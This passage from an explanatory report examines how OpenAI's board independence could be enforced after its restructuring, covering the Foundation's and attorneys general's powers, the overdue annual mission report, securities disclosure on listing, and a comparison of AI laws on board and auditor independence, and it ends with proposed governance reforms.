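The Foundation has the quickest remedy, since it can remove an OpenAI Group director without going to court. But nine of its 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and the software executive would probably be one of them. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, could raise the matter but would need four more votes for a majority. Kolter receives OpenAI Group's board papers, so he might see the evidence behind the determination long before anyone outside did. He could also urge the attorneys general to look at it.

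Members of the public can do much less. Courts rarely let citizens enforce a contract that the government made for their benefit unless the contract gives them that right, and California's memorandum does not. Campaigners can send evidence to the attorneys general. The *OpenAI Report Card* team wrote to Bonta in May 2026 that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight", but he was not obliged to reply.

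### OpenAI's first annual report on its mission

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public purpose only every two years, and only to shareholders. Paragraph 17 of California's memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report appears to have been due by late October 2026.

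OpenAI had published no report by September, according to Not For Private Gain, and none appeared to be public in early December. OpenAI has therefore not used such a report to name its independent directors or explain how it chose them.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include both, along with the members of the three committees that the agreements reserve for independent directors. It also asked how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts, and whether the SSC's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. But paragraph 17 does not mention independence. OpenAI could describe its medical research and charitable grants, leave out the board, and argue that it had complied. Progress toward a mission is also much harder to measure than profit. Experts made the same point about Anthropic in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, which reported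 that the company would have wide leeway to decide how to judge its benefit to society.

### What a stock market listing would add

A public listing would require OpenAI to disclose its findings on directors' independence and certain transactions with directors, information its critics can't get now. Mint reported that the company filed paperwork in June 2026 for a public offering and now plans to list in 2027. Companies can keep early drafts of the registration statement confidential, but they must publish the statement, which includes these disclosures, at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors.

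Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood in a company's registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors are personally liable too, unless they can show that they investigated and reasonably believed the statement was accurate.

A finding of independence is partly an opinion, so it is harder to prove false than a sales figure. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. If OpenAI wrote that its board had found the software executive independent, investors would assume that somebody had looked at her firm's payments, and they might have a claim if nobody had.

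The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also act on its own. In 2024 it penalised James Craigie, a director of the consumer goods company Church & Dwight, who had stood for election as an independent director without telling the board about his close friendship with an executive. He had paid more than $100,000 for the executive to join him on holidays. Without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, Craigie agreed to pay $175,000 and to stay off public companies' boards for five years. The SEC was enforcing the duty to give investors accurate information, as the exchanges' bright-line tests would not have covered the friendship.

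A stock listing would still leave a large gap in enforcement. OpenAI could truthfully tell investors that a director was independent under Nasdaq's rules even if she did not meet California's broader standard. Someone harmed by an unsafe model would have no claim under section 11 of the Securities Act unless they had bought shares.

### What AI laws ask of boards and auditors

AI laws do little to close this gap because they mostly regulate safety plans, incident reports and outside checks. One reason for this focus is that American courts generally apply the law of a company's state of incorporation to its internal affairs, so California and New York can regulate the safety of a Delaware company's models more easily than the membership of its board.

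The table uses the 2025 versions of two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, and legislators can change a bill substantially before a final vote.

| Measure | Directors' independence | Independence of auditors or evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | No binding rule, though it calls for a board committee | No binding rule, though it calls for an outside auditor |
| California SB 53 | Not regulated | Not regulated, but developers must disclose how they use outside assessors |
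| California SB 813 (2025 version) | Not regulated | Regulated: the attorney general considers whether a certifying body is independent of the AI industry |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | Not regulated | Regulates auditors themselves, who must register with the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Not regulated | Not regulated |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Not regulated, though it separates some executives' duties | Regulated: outside evaluators of the riskiest models should be independent, with exceptions |

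The White House accord comes closest to treating safety as a board responsibility. The leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it and promised "robust internal controls" (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). But the accord is voluntary, so nobody could use it to make a company replace a new committee filled with executives or an auditor that depended on the company's business.

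One provision of SB 53 resembles a conflict-of-interest rule. Large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer does not have to share it with that person. The reports help directors learn about problems, whether or not the directors are independent.

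The law could also support an independence standard indirectly. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI has no duty to include an independence rule in its framework, but if it wrote that only directors without significant commercial ties could approve a release, California could penalise it for breaking that rule.

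Europe's code focuses more on roles inside the company. A signatory can meet its governance commitment partly by assigning oversight of severe risks to a board committee and making a senior executive responsible for monitoring them. That executive should not also run research or product development, but this rule does not cover the outside interests of the directors on the committee.

Developers have been more willing to accept independence rules for their assessors than for their boards. OpenAI's November protocol for the four organisations examining its systems covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are both missing from the independence clause for its directors. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Such audits could help a board, but only if its members are willing to act on bad results.

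### Proposed repairs

Some critics doubt that changes to boards can do much. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compared Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concluded that all three resolve tensions in favour of financial interests, despite their different structures. They need enormous sums to train and run their models, and a better definition of independence would not reduce those costs. It might still affect a close vote on a release, and some of the proposed changes would cost very little.

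The easiest option is for the board to publish its independence standard and its reasons. OpenAI could report payments in broad ranges to keep customers' prices confidential. A written standard would also outlast the current directors. Fried, a governance expert whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about OpenAI, argued that such arrangements have to work for successors who may be less congenial. A board could still publish a weak standard and follow it fully, but the attorneys general could then object to the standard itself, which they now have to guess at.

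A stronger fix would take the final decision away from the board. Before the restructuring, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* called for someone truly independent to enforce OpenAI's obligations, either the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts. Such a body could review each determination and have a month to object.

Whoever judges whether directors are fit to serve can use that power to remove directors they find inconvenient. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, has an independent board that protects its social mission. In 2025 its parent company announced that the board's chair, who had clashed with the parent over political statements, no longer met the criteria to serve. An attorney general with political ambitions might be tempted to do something similar to a director who opposed him. Allowing the reviewer to object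 to a director, but leaving removal to a court, would reduce that risk but make the process slower.

OpenAI could also limit the number of board seats held by executives of its customers and suppliers, for example to two of the nine, and keep those executives off the SSC. This limit would be easy to check, but job titles are a poor measure of a director's financial stake in OpenAI. It could exclude a banker whose bank spends almost nothing on OpenAI's models and admit a retired investor with half her fortune in OpenAI shares. A limit based on the share of a firm's revenue, or of a director's wealth, that depends on OpenAI would be fairer, but outsiders could not verify it unless the company published the figures.

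The last proposal is to give safety committees their own staff and lawyers. The memorandum is an example of why they need separate lawyers, because a deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed it on behalf of the nonprofit. If the Foundation wanted to challenge OpenAI Group's finding that the software executive was independent, it would need advice from someone who did not work for the business.

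However, separate staff could make the committee less well informed if OpenAI's engineers saw the staff as opponents and shared only what the rules required. Giving the staff a guaranteed right to see test results and speak to the testers would help. But they would still depend on engineers to tell them which results to worry about, and engineers are more likely to do that for people they trust.
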